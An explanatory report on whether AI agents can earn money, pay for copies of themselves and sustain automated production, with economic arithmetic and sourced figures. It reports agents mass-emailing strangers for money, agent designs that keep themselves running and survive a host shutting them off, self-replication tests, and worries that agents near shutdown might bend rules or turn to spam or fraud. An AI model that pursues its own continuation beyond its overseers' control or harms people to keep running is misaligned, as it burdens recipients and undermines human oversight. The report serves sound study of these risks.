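# Self-replicating AI agents and fully automated production: the risks to the economy and to people's purchasing power

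## What does it mean for an economy to run without people?

In an economy that runs without people, machines do the work, make the business decisions and use most of what they produce. No such economy exists. In the scenarios that economists and AI researchers discuss, artificial intelligence (AI) programs earn money, pay for copies of themselves, and trade and produce with one another until firms no longer need people as workers, managers or customers. Two well-known versions, the essayist Scott Alexander's "ascended economy" and the AI researcher Andrew Critch's "production web", describe companies that come to trade mainly with other companies.

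An economy that runs without people might produce a great deal, but people could still lose purchasing power, meaning the quantity of goods and resources their income and wealth can buy at current prices. Someone who can't sell their work and owns very little would struggle to pay for food or a home, however much the machines produced.

### AI agents and value chains

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools, accounts and services, unlike a chatbot that only answers questions. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, hosts an expert group on the subject. Its summary, *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, describes agents as systems that perceive their surroundings and respond with some independence, using tools when needed to reach a goal.

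What counts as an AI agent is a matter of choice. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) required an agent to work with little supervision, plan towards a high-level goal such as "make money", change things in the world through tools, and handle loosely worded tasks. The bar was modest in practice, since a product only had to make three tool calls without help, have permission to write to a computer, and have some choice over which tools to use. Thirty widely used products met these conditions and the index's other criteria at the end of 2025.

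In *An Economy of AI Agents*, economists Hadfield and Koh (2025) use an example from the AI executive Mustafa Suleyman, in which an AI agent is told to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. An agent that could do this would have to deal with other businesses and handle money. In principle, it could also spend some of its earnings on renting computers to run more copies of itself, which would do the same. Whether any agent can support itself this way is an empirical question.

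Such an agent would still do only a small part of the work behind whatever it sold. A value chain is the sequence of steps from raw material to finished good or service, each adding value. For example, a farmer sells wheat to a miller for 20, the miller sells flour to a bakery for 50, and the bakery sells bread to households for 100. If the farmer buys no inputs, the three businesses add 20, 30 and 50, which sum to the bread's price of 100. A bakery staffed by robots would still need the miller. For the whole chain to run without people, machines would also have to grow and grind the wheat, and build and repair the tractors, ovens and power lines. A productive system's closure is the share of its inputs that it can make itself, and for a robot bakery alone that share is close to zero.

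### Worker, manager, owner, buyer

People play four roles in an economy: worker, manager, owner and buyer. Most adults play more than one at a time. For example, a nurse with a pension fund is a worker, a part-owner of several hundred companies and a buyer of groceries.

As machines take over work, people's role in managing it may be less secure than it looks. Hadfield and Koh discuss a model in which a decision passes along a chain, and whoever has the best ratio of errors fixed to errors introduced should go last. At present that is probably a person, but they don't consider this inevitable. They also cite a fact-checking experiment in which letting the AI decide alone whenever it was confident enough came close to the best possible arrangement.

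Whether an agent can own what it earns depends partly on the law. Hadfield and Koh describe two ways to make agents accountable. Lawmakers could require every agent that signs a contract to have a registered person or company behind it. Or they could give agents legal personhood, as they once did for corporations, so that each agent would hold assets in its own name that a court could seize. Without legal personhood, an agent's earnings belong to some person or company, although an agent that has the password to an account can control money it does not own.

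The role of buyer causes the most confusion. When an agent compares prices and orders a family's shopping, the family is still the buyer, because the agent spends their money and, if it has interpreted their wishes correctly, buys what they want. An agent that rents a server to keep itself running is a different kind of customer, because no person consumes what it buys, though the purchase may help an owner make a profit.

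### The circular flow

Introductory economics textbooks, such as one from the publisher Macmillan, picture money as moving in a circle between households and firms. The bread economy shows how, if for the moment nobody saves, there is no government and there is no foreign trade:

1. Firms make bread and sell it for 100.
2. They pay 60 of this to their workers as wages.
3. They pay the other 40 to their owners as profits.
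4. Households, workers and owners together, now have an income of 100.
5. They spend the 100 on the next batch of bread, and the money is back with the firms.

The same 100 appears once as spending and once as income, so statisticians can measure the size of an economy by adding up either one, as Macmillan's *National Income Accounting* explains.

Wages are only one way money gets back to households. Suppose automation cut wages from 60 to 10 and raised profits from 40 to 90. Total income would still be 100, and firms could still sell their output as long as the owners spent their 90. But more of that output would go to the owners, and a worker with no shares would lose five-sixths of their income even though the economy had not shrunk.

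### Final demand, and why a machine counts

The usual measure of an economy's size is gross domestic product (GDP), which Macmillan's *Measuring the Value of Economic Activity* defines as the market value of all final goods and services an economy produces in a given period. Including only final goods and services avoids double counting. For example, if all the sales involved in producing and selling bread add up to 170, but the finished bread is worth 100, only the 100 counts toward GDP. Saylor Academy's *Measuring Total Output and Income* notes that one can count either the final goods or the value added at each stage.

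Final demand is spending on consumption, investment, government services and net exports (exports minus imports), as opposed to inputs that production uses up. It includes investment even though investment is mostly one business buying from another. Another Macmillan textbook gives the example of a car company, whose new factory machinery counts as final spending because it will last for years and isn't closely tied to this year's cars, while the steel it buys doesn't count because it is used up in making them. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles the US accounts, uses a cutoff of one year. BEA's *Fundamental Concepts* (2019) defines fixed assets as produced assets, including structures, equipment and intellectual property, that firms use repeatedly in production for more than a year.

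Under this rule, a new data centre or robot adds to GDP directly. The electricity an agent uses and the computing time its owner rents to run a business count only as part of the price of what the agent helps to make.

So GDP can be large while people consume little. If the owners in the bread economy save 20 of their profits and lend it to firms that buy ovens, final demand is 80 of bread and 20 of ovens, and GDP is still 100. It would also be 100 with 5 of bread and 95 of ovens. Whether such an economy could last depends on how it grows and who would want the ovens, which can't be determined from GDP accounting.

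Real economies are nowhere near that point. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US economic activity, according to the Daily Herald, an Illinois newspaper. Private investment was 17.7% of US GDP in 2025, slightly lower than the year before, according to *Shares of gross domestic product* (2026) from FRED, the data service of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. The US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% from July to September 2026, up from 2.2% in the previous quarter. BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) attributes the pickup mainly to faster investment and a recovery in government spending. Consumer spending also rose.

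### Who gets the income, and who spends it

The labour share is the part of national income that workers receive in wages and benefits, with the rest going to profits, dividends, rents and interest (Axios, *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, 2026). In the bread economy, the labour share is 60%.

Labor's share of income in the United States has been falling. It was 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS, 2026). Popular Information's *A new low for American workers* (2026) puts it at 63.9% at the start of 2000, but that number comes from a page BLS published in 2017, so the drop of eleven points is approximate. The decline continued in the third quarter, when FRED's *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026), an index in which 2017 equals 100, fell to 93.7 from 94.4. These numbers can't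 show how much of the decline is due to AI, and much of the fall since 2000 happened before AI agents existed.

A lower labour share does not have to make workers poorer either. If output doubled from 100 to 200 and wages rose from 60 to 90 while prices stayed the same, the labour share would fall from 60% to 45%, but workers could buy 50% more.

Total spending depends on who receives the money. The marginal propensity to consume is the share of an extra unit of income that a household spends. People with small savings tend to spend nearly all of it, while rich people tend to spend much less. Suppose, for illustration, that the share is 0.9 for workers and 0.5 for owners. If 10 moves from wages to profits, workers cut their spending by 9 and owners raise theirs by 5, so consumption falls by 4. Firms will then sell less unless investment, government spending or exports rise by the same amount.

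The firm that shifted the 10 will hardly notice the lost sales, because most of them belong to other firms. Economists call this an externality. It is a cost or benefit of a decision that falls on people who had no part in it, and that the decision-maker neither pays for nor gets paid for. The standard example is factory smoke that dirties a neighbour's washing. The sales that other firms lose when one firm's layoffs cut its workers' spending are a demand externality.

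### Three separate claims

Accounts of an economy without people make three claims: AI agents multiply, they supply one another, and people can no longer afford to buy things. These accounts usually present the claims as a single sequence, but each can be true when the other two are false.

*Agents reproduce.* An agent might sell translations to small shops. It earns 12 a month, pays 10 for computing and fees, and saves 2, so after five months it can pay for a copy's first month. The copies do the same. This is a self-replicating economic agent, and if customers keep coming, there will soon be many of them. Yet people still make the chips, run the power stations and buy the translations, so the machines don't form a closed economy. Some translators may lose work, but shopkeepers get a cheaper service, and people as a whole can buy at least as much as before.

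*Machines sustain production without people.* On an imaginary island, robots run the farms, mines, power plant and repair shops, make all their own spare parts, and replace worn-out machines one for one. A single control system directs them, earns no income and makes no copies of itself. The islanders own everything in equal shares and divide the output equally, so they can all buy what they could before, even though none of them has a job. If one family owned the island instead, the robots could run in the same way, but everyone else might be destitute.

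*People lose purchasing power.* This can happen without self-copying agents or a closed loop of machines, if prices rise faster than pay. BLS reported that real hourly compensation in the United States, which is pay and benefits adjusted for consumer prices, fell at an annual rate of 3.3% in the second quarter of 2026, so an hour of work bought less. The loss over the full year was only 0.1%, and the measure leaves out how many hours people work and what they earn from property.

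Evidence for one claim is therefore weak evidence for the others. A demonstration that an agent can copy itself onto a rented server is little evidence that robots can run a copper mine, and neither ability would show who would own the mine.

### What makes a harm systemic

A single firm can automate badly or go bankrupt and do little harm beyond its staff, creditors and customers. A harm is systemic when it spreads through the links between firms and households and no single firm can stop it.

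One such link is shared technology. Hadfield and Koh warn that if many firms run copies of the same agent, the copies may make the same mistakes at the same time, whereas the errors of many different people would partly cancel out. This could happen with the products now on sale, since Staufer and colleagues found that nearly all of the thirty agents they studied rely on three families of models, GPT, Claude and Gemini.

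The circular flow is another link, and every firm in it could be acting sensibly. Suppose a hundred equal firms sell to the same households, and one of them replaces workers who earned 10 with much cheaper software. Those workers spend 9 less, spread over all hundred firms, so the firm that laid them off loses about 0.09 in sales and saves most of the 10. Its manager may see what would happen if every firm did this, but keeping the workers would still cost the firm nearly 10 and would not stop the other ninety-nine from replacing theirs.

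## Can an AI agent earn its keep and pay for copies of itself?

An AI agent can pay for copies of itself if it earns more than it costs to run, and the copies can keep multiplying if they do the same. Agents have already earned small sums from strangers, and a network of servers has bought copies of itself on a simulated market. Both earning money and buying copies in a real market is harder, mostly because agents struggle to find paying customers.

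### Four levels of independence

Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, describe how an agent might come to support itself. By a self-sovereign agent they mean an AI system that keeps itself running by acquiring and spending its own resources, and that plans and acts online without continuing help from people. They set out four levels on the way there:

1. A person or company (the sponsor) supplies the accounts, the computing and the money. The agent stops when the sponsor stops paying.
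2. The agent earns enough to cover its own costs, but it still runs in one place and stops if that one host shuts it off.
3. The agent also pays for copies, which can carry on if the original stops. An agent together with all the copies descended from it is a lineage.
4. The lineage also changes its methods and its code as prices, customers and rules change.

A self-replicating economic agent is at level 3. Qu and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that no fully self-sovereign agent exists yet, but they consider one possible in the near term.

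Level 2 begins at the break-even condition, which compares income and costs over the same period, such as a day or a week:

expected revenue ≥ model use + paid tools + hosting + transaction fees + failed attempts

Failed attempts can be the largest of these costs. Suppose an agent takes on design jobs that pay $200 each, but only if the client accepts the work. If clients accept 2.5% of its attempts, it earns an average of $5 per attempt and loses money if its average cost is higher. If they accept half, it can spend up to $100 per attempt before losing money.

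An agent can also meet the condition on average and still go broke. Suppose one costs $8 a day and makes a $300 sale about once every 30 days, an average of $10 a day. If it starts with $40, it can last five days without a sale, and it has an 84% chance of making none in that time. A new agent therefore needs savings or a patient sponsor even if its business is sound.

At Level 3, new copies must appear faster than existing ones disappear. If each copy has a 5% chance per day of producing another and a 3% chance of shutting down, the lineage grows by about 2% a day. If the two rates are swapped, it shrinks by about 2% a day. Qu and colleagues are thinking of copies that a hosting company or platform removes, but a copy that runs out of money reduces the lineage just as much.

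### The arithmetic of copying

Suppose an agent earns $12 a day, costs $8 a day to run, and needs $40 to set up a copy. It saves $4 a day, so it can pay for a copy after ten days. If every copy does equally well, the number of agents doubles every ten days, growing from one to 8 after a month and 128 after ten weeks.

A copy also has to last long enough to recover the $40 it cost. One that stops working after a week has saved only $28. If that is typical, the lineage will shrink, even though every copy makes a profit each day it runs.

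Total customer spending limits how many copies can support themselves. If customers spend $1,600 a day, 133 copies can earn $12 a day each. Beyond that, more copies share the same money. With 160 copies, each earns $10 a day and needs 20 days to save for another copy. With 200, each earns $8, which only covers its costs, so the number of copies stops growing.

An owner who collected all the profits would stop making copies much sooner. At 133 copies, the lineage makes a profit of about $530 a day. The next 67 copies would bring in almost no extra revenue and cost $536 a day to run, which would wipe out that profit. The lineage reaches 200 copies only if each copy looks after its own balance and ignores the customers it takes from the others.

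Cheaper computing would allow more copies without bringing in more money. If the daily cost of running a copy fell from $8 to $4, the same market could support 400 copies, but their combined income would still be $1,600 a day.

So it matters who keeps the copies' earnings, and Qu and colleagues describe three arrangements:

- Each copy has its own wallet and keeps everything it earns, and the developer gets nothing.
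- All the copies pay into and draw on one shared wallet. The developer can profit from it, and can also halt the copying by withdrawing the money.
- Each copy has a private wallet and, once the balance passes a set level, sends part of the surplus to the developer as a kind of tax.

In the example, sharing a wallet would speed up the copying, since two agents that save together have $40 after five days. A tax of half the surplus would slow it down, to 20 days per copy. Qu and colleagues expect the shared and taxed wallets to appear first, because they pay the developer. If so, the first lineages will resemble ordinary businesses, with an owner who has a reason to stop at 133. (Whether the law would let an agent own its wallet is a separate matter.)

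### Copying on a simulated market

Copying no longer looks like the hard part. In *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money*, Dogariu and Pouwelse (2026) wrote software that rents a server, pays for it in bitcoin, and sets up copies of itself on further servers. Each server distributes videos that anyone may legally share. The software follows fixed rules instead of planning with a language model, so it is much simpler than an AI agent, but it faces the same break-even condition.

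Every twelve hours, a server checks its funds. If it has less than 30 days' rent, it buys more. If it has plenty, it sets up a copy and gives it 30 days' rent plus 40% of the remaining bitcoin. With the default settings, it only does this if it will still have enough for 90 days afterwards. A server about to run out of money sends what it has left to the richest known server.

Dogariu and Pouwelse ran this code on a private version of the bitcoin network and an imitation of the server-rental market, at about 22 seconds per simulated day. In the first run, they gave the original server €10,000 and no income. It grew into a network of 33 servers within 25 days. Then the money ran down, and the last server expired on day 153. Rent was €3.27 a day per server, so €10,000 would have kept a single server running for more than eight years.

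In the second run, the servers had an income, and the network lasted all 510 days, mostly with 40 to 80 servers. It set up 268 servers and lost 190. The experimenters paused the income whenever the network reached 60 servers because their computer couldn't handle many more, and the run ended when the computer crashed.

In that run, the servers never had to find a customer because the income came from the experimenters. They set it at ten times the rent, partly because the simulation lost about half of the payments. At real prices, the network would have to charge about €241 a month to store a terabyte, while commercial providers charge €20 to €25. Dogariu and Pouwelse accept that it can't compete on price. They suggest that people might pay extra for material they can't get elsewhere, but leave how to charge for it to later work.

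Each server had a caution setting, which it passed on to its copies with small random changes. While income was flowing, the less cautious servers made copies about 50% faster than the cautious ones, and they were no more likely to expire when income stopped. This favoured the less cautious lineages, but the pauses in income were short, and a long one might have favoured caution.

The UK government's AI Security Institute has tested whether AI models can carry out the steps of copying themselves. In December 2025 it reported that two leading models succeeded in more than 60% of its self-replication tests, though it thought they were unlikely to succeed in real conditions. In its RepliBench tests, published in April 2025, the best model had a better than even chance of succeeding within ten tries on 15 of 20 kinds of task. Both results predate the current models, which are more capable.

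### Selling to people

Earning money takes different skills, and the best-known test of them, the Remote Labor Index, uses real freelance projects in areas such as 3D animation, game development and architectural design. It measures whether an agent can deliver a finished job to a professional standard. Qu and colleagues cite a score of 2.5% from 2025. Agents have improved a great deal since then, so that score is a starting point and poor evidence of what they can do now.

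An agent must finish jobs to break even, but it can finish a job and still lose money on it. Qu and colleagues point out that researchers lack good tests that measure revenue and cost together. They mention an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, or about ten cents a post. They also mention a model whose maker puts its running cost at about $1 an hour. Running continuously for a week at that price would cost $168, leaving the blogging agent about $32 for all its other expenses.

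To run a shop, an agent must also set prices and manage stock. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic put its Claude model in charge of a small shop in its San Francisco office, while people restocked the shelves. The shop lost money over about a month, partly because Claude sold some goods below cost and let customers talk it into discounts. A second version, with newer models and stricter procedures, did better.

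Some agents have made their money from cryptocurrency. Truth Terminal, a chatbot with its own social media account and crypto wallet, is an early example. Most such projects rely on issuing meme coins, tokens whose price depends largely on how much attention they get. Qu and colleagues consider these projects fragile because a single change in a platform's policy could end their income.

Other developers want agents to support themselves through paid work. Automaton, an open-source project that Conway Research published in 2026, builds the break-even condition into the software. According to COAI Research's *When AI Earns Its Own Existence*, an Automaton agent creates a crypto wallet, looks for work and shuts down if it can't pay for its computing. A successful agent can create child agents, which start with the same three written rules and develop their own strategies. This is a design for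 a level 3 agent, and the code exists, but it doesn't guarantee that an agent will find paying customers.

COAI Research, which works on AI safety, worries about what such an agent would do when its money was nearly gone. Automaton's first rule forbids harm and its second requires honest work, but an agent about to shut down has a reason to interpret both loosely. Qu and colleagues similarly worry that an agent looking for steady revenue might discover that spam or fraud pays better than legal work. COAI Research thinks, though, that the current versions probably aren't capable of serious harm.

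### The iLands agents

A much larger trial began in July 2026, when a company called iLands opened a platform on which people create agents that are supposed to pay for their own computing. According to a post by its founder, Kaixin Tang, that Smith (2026) shared in September, more than 27,000 agents were spending an average of 230 of the platform's tokens a day, or about 23 cents, since 1,000 tokens buy roughly $1 of computing. New agents started with 3,000 to 10,000 tokens, enough for two to six weeks at that rate, and the company was still covering much of the cost.

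An average agent costs 23 cents a day to run, so one $25 sale would keep it running for more than three months. Many agents tried to cover this cost by emailing strangers. In *The Worst Spam Emails* (2026), Smith, who writes the newsletter Tedium, reports receiving over a dozen such emails in three days. Most of the senders offered to do his research for him, at around $25 a time.

*AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide* (Koebler, 2026) lists some of the other offers. One agent offered to check the facts in an article for $20, another to watch surveillance cameras and describe what happened, and a third to explain, for a fee, what an AI agent is. Jeff Sebo, a New York University professor who studies AI consciousness and welfare, received about 40 emails in a week, most of which asked for money in some way.

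Few recipients seem to have paid. *AI Has Learned to Panhandle* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes an agent called Yun that had spent two weeks trying to earn its first $20 and had received no orders through its service listing in 26 days. Koebler notes that many of the agents were writing to journalists about how little they earned, and that one offered a story tip that almost nobody was buying what agents were selling.

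An agent can send an email for almost nothing, but reading it takes a person's time. This is an externality, like factory smoke, and it grows with the number of agents, whether or not they sell anything. Tang apologised to Sebo and said the company had added a way to unsubscribe.

Some of the agents have found customers. In October 2026, iLands' *The User-Generated Agent Network* showed one agent that had earned $25 for a history of a railway tunnel, another that had earned $25 for a bassline, a third that had licensed two songs for $100, and a fourth with a $105 contract to make a business easier to find locally. Any of these amounts would cover an average agent's costs for months, although an agent that does paid work probably uses more computing than average. The company chose which agents to display, out of 77,508 active ones.

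Users had created 170,188 agents by 1 December, and more than 70,000 were active each day, according to 网易's *从完成任务到定义任务* (2026), a Chinese news report that relies on the company's own figures. If each agent still cost 23 cents a day, 70,000 agents would need about $16,000 a day, or some 640 sales at $25 each. The rise in numbers isn't evidence of self-replication, because people created these agents and the agents did not have to earn anything first.

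Smaller trials have gone no better. An AI agent that blogs as samiopenlife reported earning $50 and spending $2,370 in 79 days, so its income covered about 2% of its costs. On 1 September 2026, another agent's operator signed it up to seven job boards for AI agents. It won 192 tasks and earned nothing, according to Trends.vc's *How AI Became Worth Less Than The Workers It Replaced*. These are only two agents, and the first result is self-reported, so they show what can happen but not how common it is.

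### Selling to one another

If people won't buy from them, agents might still be able to support themselves by trading with each other. Zhang and Shang (2026), in *AI Agent Economics*, tested something close to this in 24 simulated worlds. Each world ran for 25 days and had six identical agents, built on either GPT or DeepSeek models. An agent started with 38 units of energy and used 3 a day, plus 0.08 for every call to its model. In 20 of the worlds, an agent that ran out of energy stopped permanently.

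Agents could give or lend energy to one another, but they could create more only by solving cybersecurity puzzles. Three new puzzles appeared each day, with rewards of 14, 22 and 34.

In the 12 worlds of the main experiment, the agents earned 944 units and were charged about 3,840. Their starting energy covered most of the difference, and the average agent lasted 11 of the 25 days. The puzzles were worth 70 units a day and six agents needed about 29, so they could have kept going by solving fewer than half. But across all 12 worlds they submitted only 89 answers, 62 of them correct.

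Some of the trouble came from how the work was shared out. In half of these worlds, the agents elected an agent to assign the puzzles. In the other half, they held the same elections, but the winner had no power and the system assigned the puzzles at random. The worlds where the winner assigned the puzzles had fewer days when nobody got any work, but the winners also gave more of the work to themselves, and energy became more unequally distributed.

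The agents helped one another, making 86 transfers worth 135 units in total. In 32 of these, an agent that was about to run out of energy received enough to cover its next daily charge, and most of those agents were still running a day later. There was only one transfer in the four worlds where running out of energy had no consequences, compared with 41 in the matching worlds where it did. So the agents, which had no instructions to trade or lend, seem to have responded to a real need.

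Even so, a transfer only moves energy from one agent to another. A group that uses four units for every one it earns will run out, however generously its members share. The same is true of agents that pay each other in dollars. As long as they rent computers, the group has to earn money from outsiders, unless it can make its own chips and electricity.

Agents may also buy little from people. RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, lets AI agents hire people for tasks in the physical world. Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026) describes a reporter who offered his services there for two days and earned nothing. The site was only days old then, so his experience may be weak evidence of what agents buy now.

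### Paying without a bank account

An agent that does find a customer has to get paid. It can't open a bank account, because banks only accept legally recognised people or companies as clients. Card payments are also too expensive for very small jobs. *The Agent Economy* (Xu, 2026) gives a typical minimum fee of $0.30 plus a percentage, so if one agent charged another $0.001 for a single answer from a model, the fee would be 300 times the price.

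Xu argues that agents should use blockchains (shared digital ledgers) because some can process a payment for a fraction of a cent. Companies have also started to build payment systems for agents. Qu and colleagues name two, Google's AP2 and x402, that would let an agent authorise payments without a person approving each one. These payment methods reduce the transaction fees in the break-even condition and let agents sell services priced too low for card payments.

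The amount of money that flows through such systems is a poor guide to whether agents can support themselves. If two agents send the same dollar back and forth a thousand times, they generate $1,000 of payments but earn nothing and lose money on fees. A useful figure would exclude transfers between agents with the same owner and subtract what the agents spent on computing from what outsiders paid them.

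### What holds agents back now

A lack of buyers holds back the iLands agents more than the price of computing does. They cost 23 cents a day on average, and over 80% of their calls go to cheap models. Cheaper computing would help an agent that spends $30 a day and earns 60 cents, but computing would have to become 50 times cheaper for that agent to break even.

Part of the reason is that customers can usually get the same thing without the agent. Tangermann points out that if Futurism, the site he writes for, wanted AI-written articles, it could get them free from ChatGPT. The agent resells the output of a model that anyone can use, and so do thousands of others. When competitors can enter this easily, prices tend to fall until they barely cover costs, as with the 200 copies in the example. Better models won't change this by themselves, because every competitor gets them at about the same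 time.

The other constraint is reliability, which better models do improve. Jobs that pay well tend to be long. Qu and colleagues explain that agents build on their own earlier output, so a small early mistake can spoil everything that follows. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time, and never notices its errors, will complete a 100-step job correctly 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it would succeed 90% of the time. An agent that tries to improve itself by changing its own memory or instructions may also break something that used to work.

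Qu and colleagues reply to the sceptics that an agent needs only one line of work that is profitable for long enough to build up some savings. This seems right, so a few self-supporting agents could appear suddenly, if they haven't already. But a narrow line of work is a small market, which can't support many copies. To become large enough to matter to the wider economy, a lineage of agents would have to keep finding new things to sell that competitors couldn't immediately start selling too.

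An agent's reputation with a particular customer might be one such thing. In October 2026 an iLands agent wrote to the developer of an open-source security tool about a serious flaw that the developer's own tests had missed. The developer thanked it and paid it for several more jobs, 网易 reports. After the third payment, of $50, the developer offered to cover its server and computing bills every month if it accepted the developer as its only main user and answered within an hour. The agent turned this down and asked to be paid by the job. If it had accepted, it would have been back at level 1, with a person paying its bills.

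## How much of a production chain can run without people today?

No production chain runs without people from the mine to the finished product. Some steps need very few workers, but people still install machines, repair them and deal with whatever goes wrong. AI agents depend on this work because they run on computers that people have to build and power.

### From the mine to the data centre

An industrial robot that takes instructions from an AI model needs copper for its motors, chips for its controller and a data centre to run the model. Its production chain starts at a mine, where many of the trucks that haul ore from the pit to the crusher no longer have drivers. The Japanese manufacturer Komatsu introduced the first commercial driverless truck system in 2008 and has now put its 1,000th very large driverless truck into service, Mining Connection reports.

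GlobalData's *Development of Autonomous Trucks in the Global Mining Sector, 2026* counted 5,684 autonomous haul trucks at surface mines in July 2026, about two-thirds of them in China. The count includes some trucks that could drive themselves but don't yet. According to Mining Technology, GlobalData had counted 3,832 a year earlier and expected close to 5,000 by the end of 2030. The total passed that forecast more than four years early.

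In a mine with driverless trucks, people still plan the pit, set the explosives, repair the trucks and steer some of the machines from an office. Automation is also concentrated in a few places. GlobalData tracks autonomous or remote-controlled equipment at almost 300 mines, and ten of them have 30% of the equipment, according to Mining Technology. One of the most advanced mines is the Yimin coal mine in China, where Pitts, in a mining trade magazine, describes 100 electric trucks without cabs.

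A refinery then turns the ore into metal. Software keeps the temperatures and flows steady while a small crew watches from a control room, but people do most of the repairs when furnaces wear out or pumps clog.

The metal goes to component factories, which use many robots. The world had 4,664,000 industrial robots in 2024, 9% more than the year before, and China installed 54% of the new ones, according to Robotics & Automation News (2025). The total has since passed five million, according to Euronews' *Five million robots now work in factories as humanoid hype is tested* (2026). Yet even South Korea, which uses robots most heavily, has only about one for every eight manufacturing workers (1,220 per 10,000). Germany has one for every 22, according to figures from the International Federation of Robotics, an industry body.

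Some factories can run for hours or days with the lights off and nobody on the floor. This idea is old, as is the idea of robots building robots. Freitas and Zachary (1981) describe a plant that the Japanese company Fanuc planned to open in 1980, where robots supervised by 100 people would make other robots. They also describe a Japanese government study from the 1970s that proposed a factory with a crew of ten instead of about 750 workers. Both plans still included human workers, and the factories would have bought materials from suppliers that employed many more.

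In chip plants, overhead vehicles carry silicon wafers between machines, partly because people bring in dust. Engineers still install, adjust and repair the machines, often with help from the companies that built them.

Driverless trucks could carry the finished goods. More than 20 US states allowed them by the end of 2025, according to S&P Global (2025), though legal permission doesn't mean they are in use. In the data centre, software can move work off a failed server, but a technician has to replace the server.

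### Humanoid robots at work

Repairs and odd jobs are hard to automate because they happen in awkward places and differ each time. Developers of humanoid robots hope to automate this work with machines that can use the same tools and stairs as people.

Counterpoint Research (2026) counted more than 22,000 humanoid robots shipped in the first half of 2026, nearly four times as many as a year earlier. But over 60% were for entertainment, research or collecting training data. Manufacturing took 13% and warehouses 5%, or about 4,000 robots between them. TechNode (2026) estimates 19,100 shipments, with more than 70% for "industrial and commercial" uses. The shares may differ partly because a robot that a company hires out for shows could count as commercial.

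Another 16,000 humanoids shipped from July to September, mostly because of demand from places such as theme parks and shops, according to a Counterpoint figure in HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index*.

Many of the humanoid robots that ship do little work. Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026) cites an estimate by Alex Zhou, founder of the robotics company LinkerBot, that customers installed about 20,000 humanoids in 2025 but only a few thousand are working. The total is uncertain, because the research firm Omdia counted just over 13,000 shipments that year, according to Fortune (2026). Agility Robotics, a US maker that listed on the stock market in November, earned $174,362 in revenue in the first half of 2026 and had three robots at its best-known customer.

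The logistics company GXO plans to use up to 1,000 humanoid robots over four years if trials succeed, according to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026). The International Federation of Robotics doesn't expect humanoids to become general factory helpers in the near or medium term. It may be right, but mining trucks exceeded forecasts that had also looked sensible.

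### Closure and the lunar factory

Robots could do all the work in a factory and still depend on parts that only people can make. In the summer of 1980, a NASA study group tried to design a factory without this dependence. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) describes the design, a 100-ton "seed" of robots, chemical equipment and solar panels that would land on the Moon and mine the soil. It would make 100 tons of its own parts a year, enough to double in size.

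The main difficulty was closure, which the group divided into three questions:

- **Matter:** can the factory make all its parts and materials?
- **Energy:** can it generate enough power, in the right form?
- **Information:** can it control every step without outside help?

Earlier studies of manufacturing in space had estimated that 90% to 96% closure of matter was possible for some uses. The group called the rest "vitamin parts". These were light but hard to make, such as microchips, ball bearings and precision instruments, and a rocket would bring them from Earth.

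The factory would have to process much more lunar soil to supply all of its materials locally than to supply 90% of them. The group calculated that supplying 90% would take between 2 and 14 kilograms of soil for each kilogram of new factory. Supplying all of them would take 45 kilograms for a simplified factory that used 18 chemical elements, and 2,984 kilograms for one that used the 84 elements in a design based on US industry. Some of these elements are so rare in lunar soil that the factory would have to process a huge amount to get even a little.

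A factory that can't make ball bearings can add a machine that does, but that machine has its own parts, which may require more machines. The process ends only if each new part requires, on average, less than one further new part. The group concluded that full closure was possible in principle, though importing a few parts might make more sense at first. It also concluded that the minimum size of a self-sufficient machine economy was unknown.

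The group measured closure by weight, which suits a Moon base because launch companies charge by the kilogram. On Earth, value matters more. Suppose automated factories make all but one kilogram of a 50-kilogram robot that costs $20,000. Its closure is 98% by weight, but if the last kilogram contains $6,000 worth of chips and bearings, its closure is only 70% by value.

### Why the last few per cent matter

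Suppose a group of automated factories makes 95% of its inputs by value and buys the other 5% from people. If people can supply $5 billion of these inputs a year, the factories can use at most $100 billion of inputs a year. Once they reach this limit, if the supply from people grows by 3% a year, the factories can grow no faster than that, however quickly their robots could build more robots.

Raising closure from 95% to 99% would lift the limit fivefold, to $500 billion, but this gain would happen only once, and growth would then fall back to 3%. The calculation assumes that the factories always need the same inputs in the same proportions. In practice, they might redesign their products to use fewer scarce parts, or pay people more to supply those parts faster.

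People can also limit the speed of a production chain. An order might take 100 days, with ten days of human work and 90 days of machine work, one step after another. If the machines become 100 times faster, their part takes 0.9 days and the whole order takes 10.9 days, so the chain is about nine times faster. Even infinitely fast machines would make it only ten times faster. If the human part were one day out of 100, machines that were 100 times faster would speed up the chain about 50 times.

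Hiring more people would let the factory handle more orders at once, but it wouldn't shorten any single order unless they could divide the ten days of work between them.

### How fast could a robot economy double?

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, estimates that physical output could double roughly every year if machines did all the work. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do the work people do at a competitive cost.

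He uses input-output tables, in which the US government records what each of about 400 industries buys from the others. For example, the tables show how much steel goes into a dollar's worth of machinery and how much electricity goes into a dollar's worth of steel. He adds the buildings and equipment each industry needs and how fast they wear out. From these he calculates the fastest rate at which all the industries could grow together if all their output went into further production.

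His longer technical article, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, starts with free labour and adds costs and delays one at a time:

| Assumption added | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| Labour is free and factories reinvest everything | 0.8 years |
| Robots cost $30,000 each, and AI needs computers | 0.9 years |
| Mining gets harder and clean energy replaces fossil fuels | 1.0 years |
| Equipment takes one month to come into use and buildings six | 1.2 years |
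| People consume part of the output | 2.2 years |

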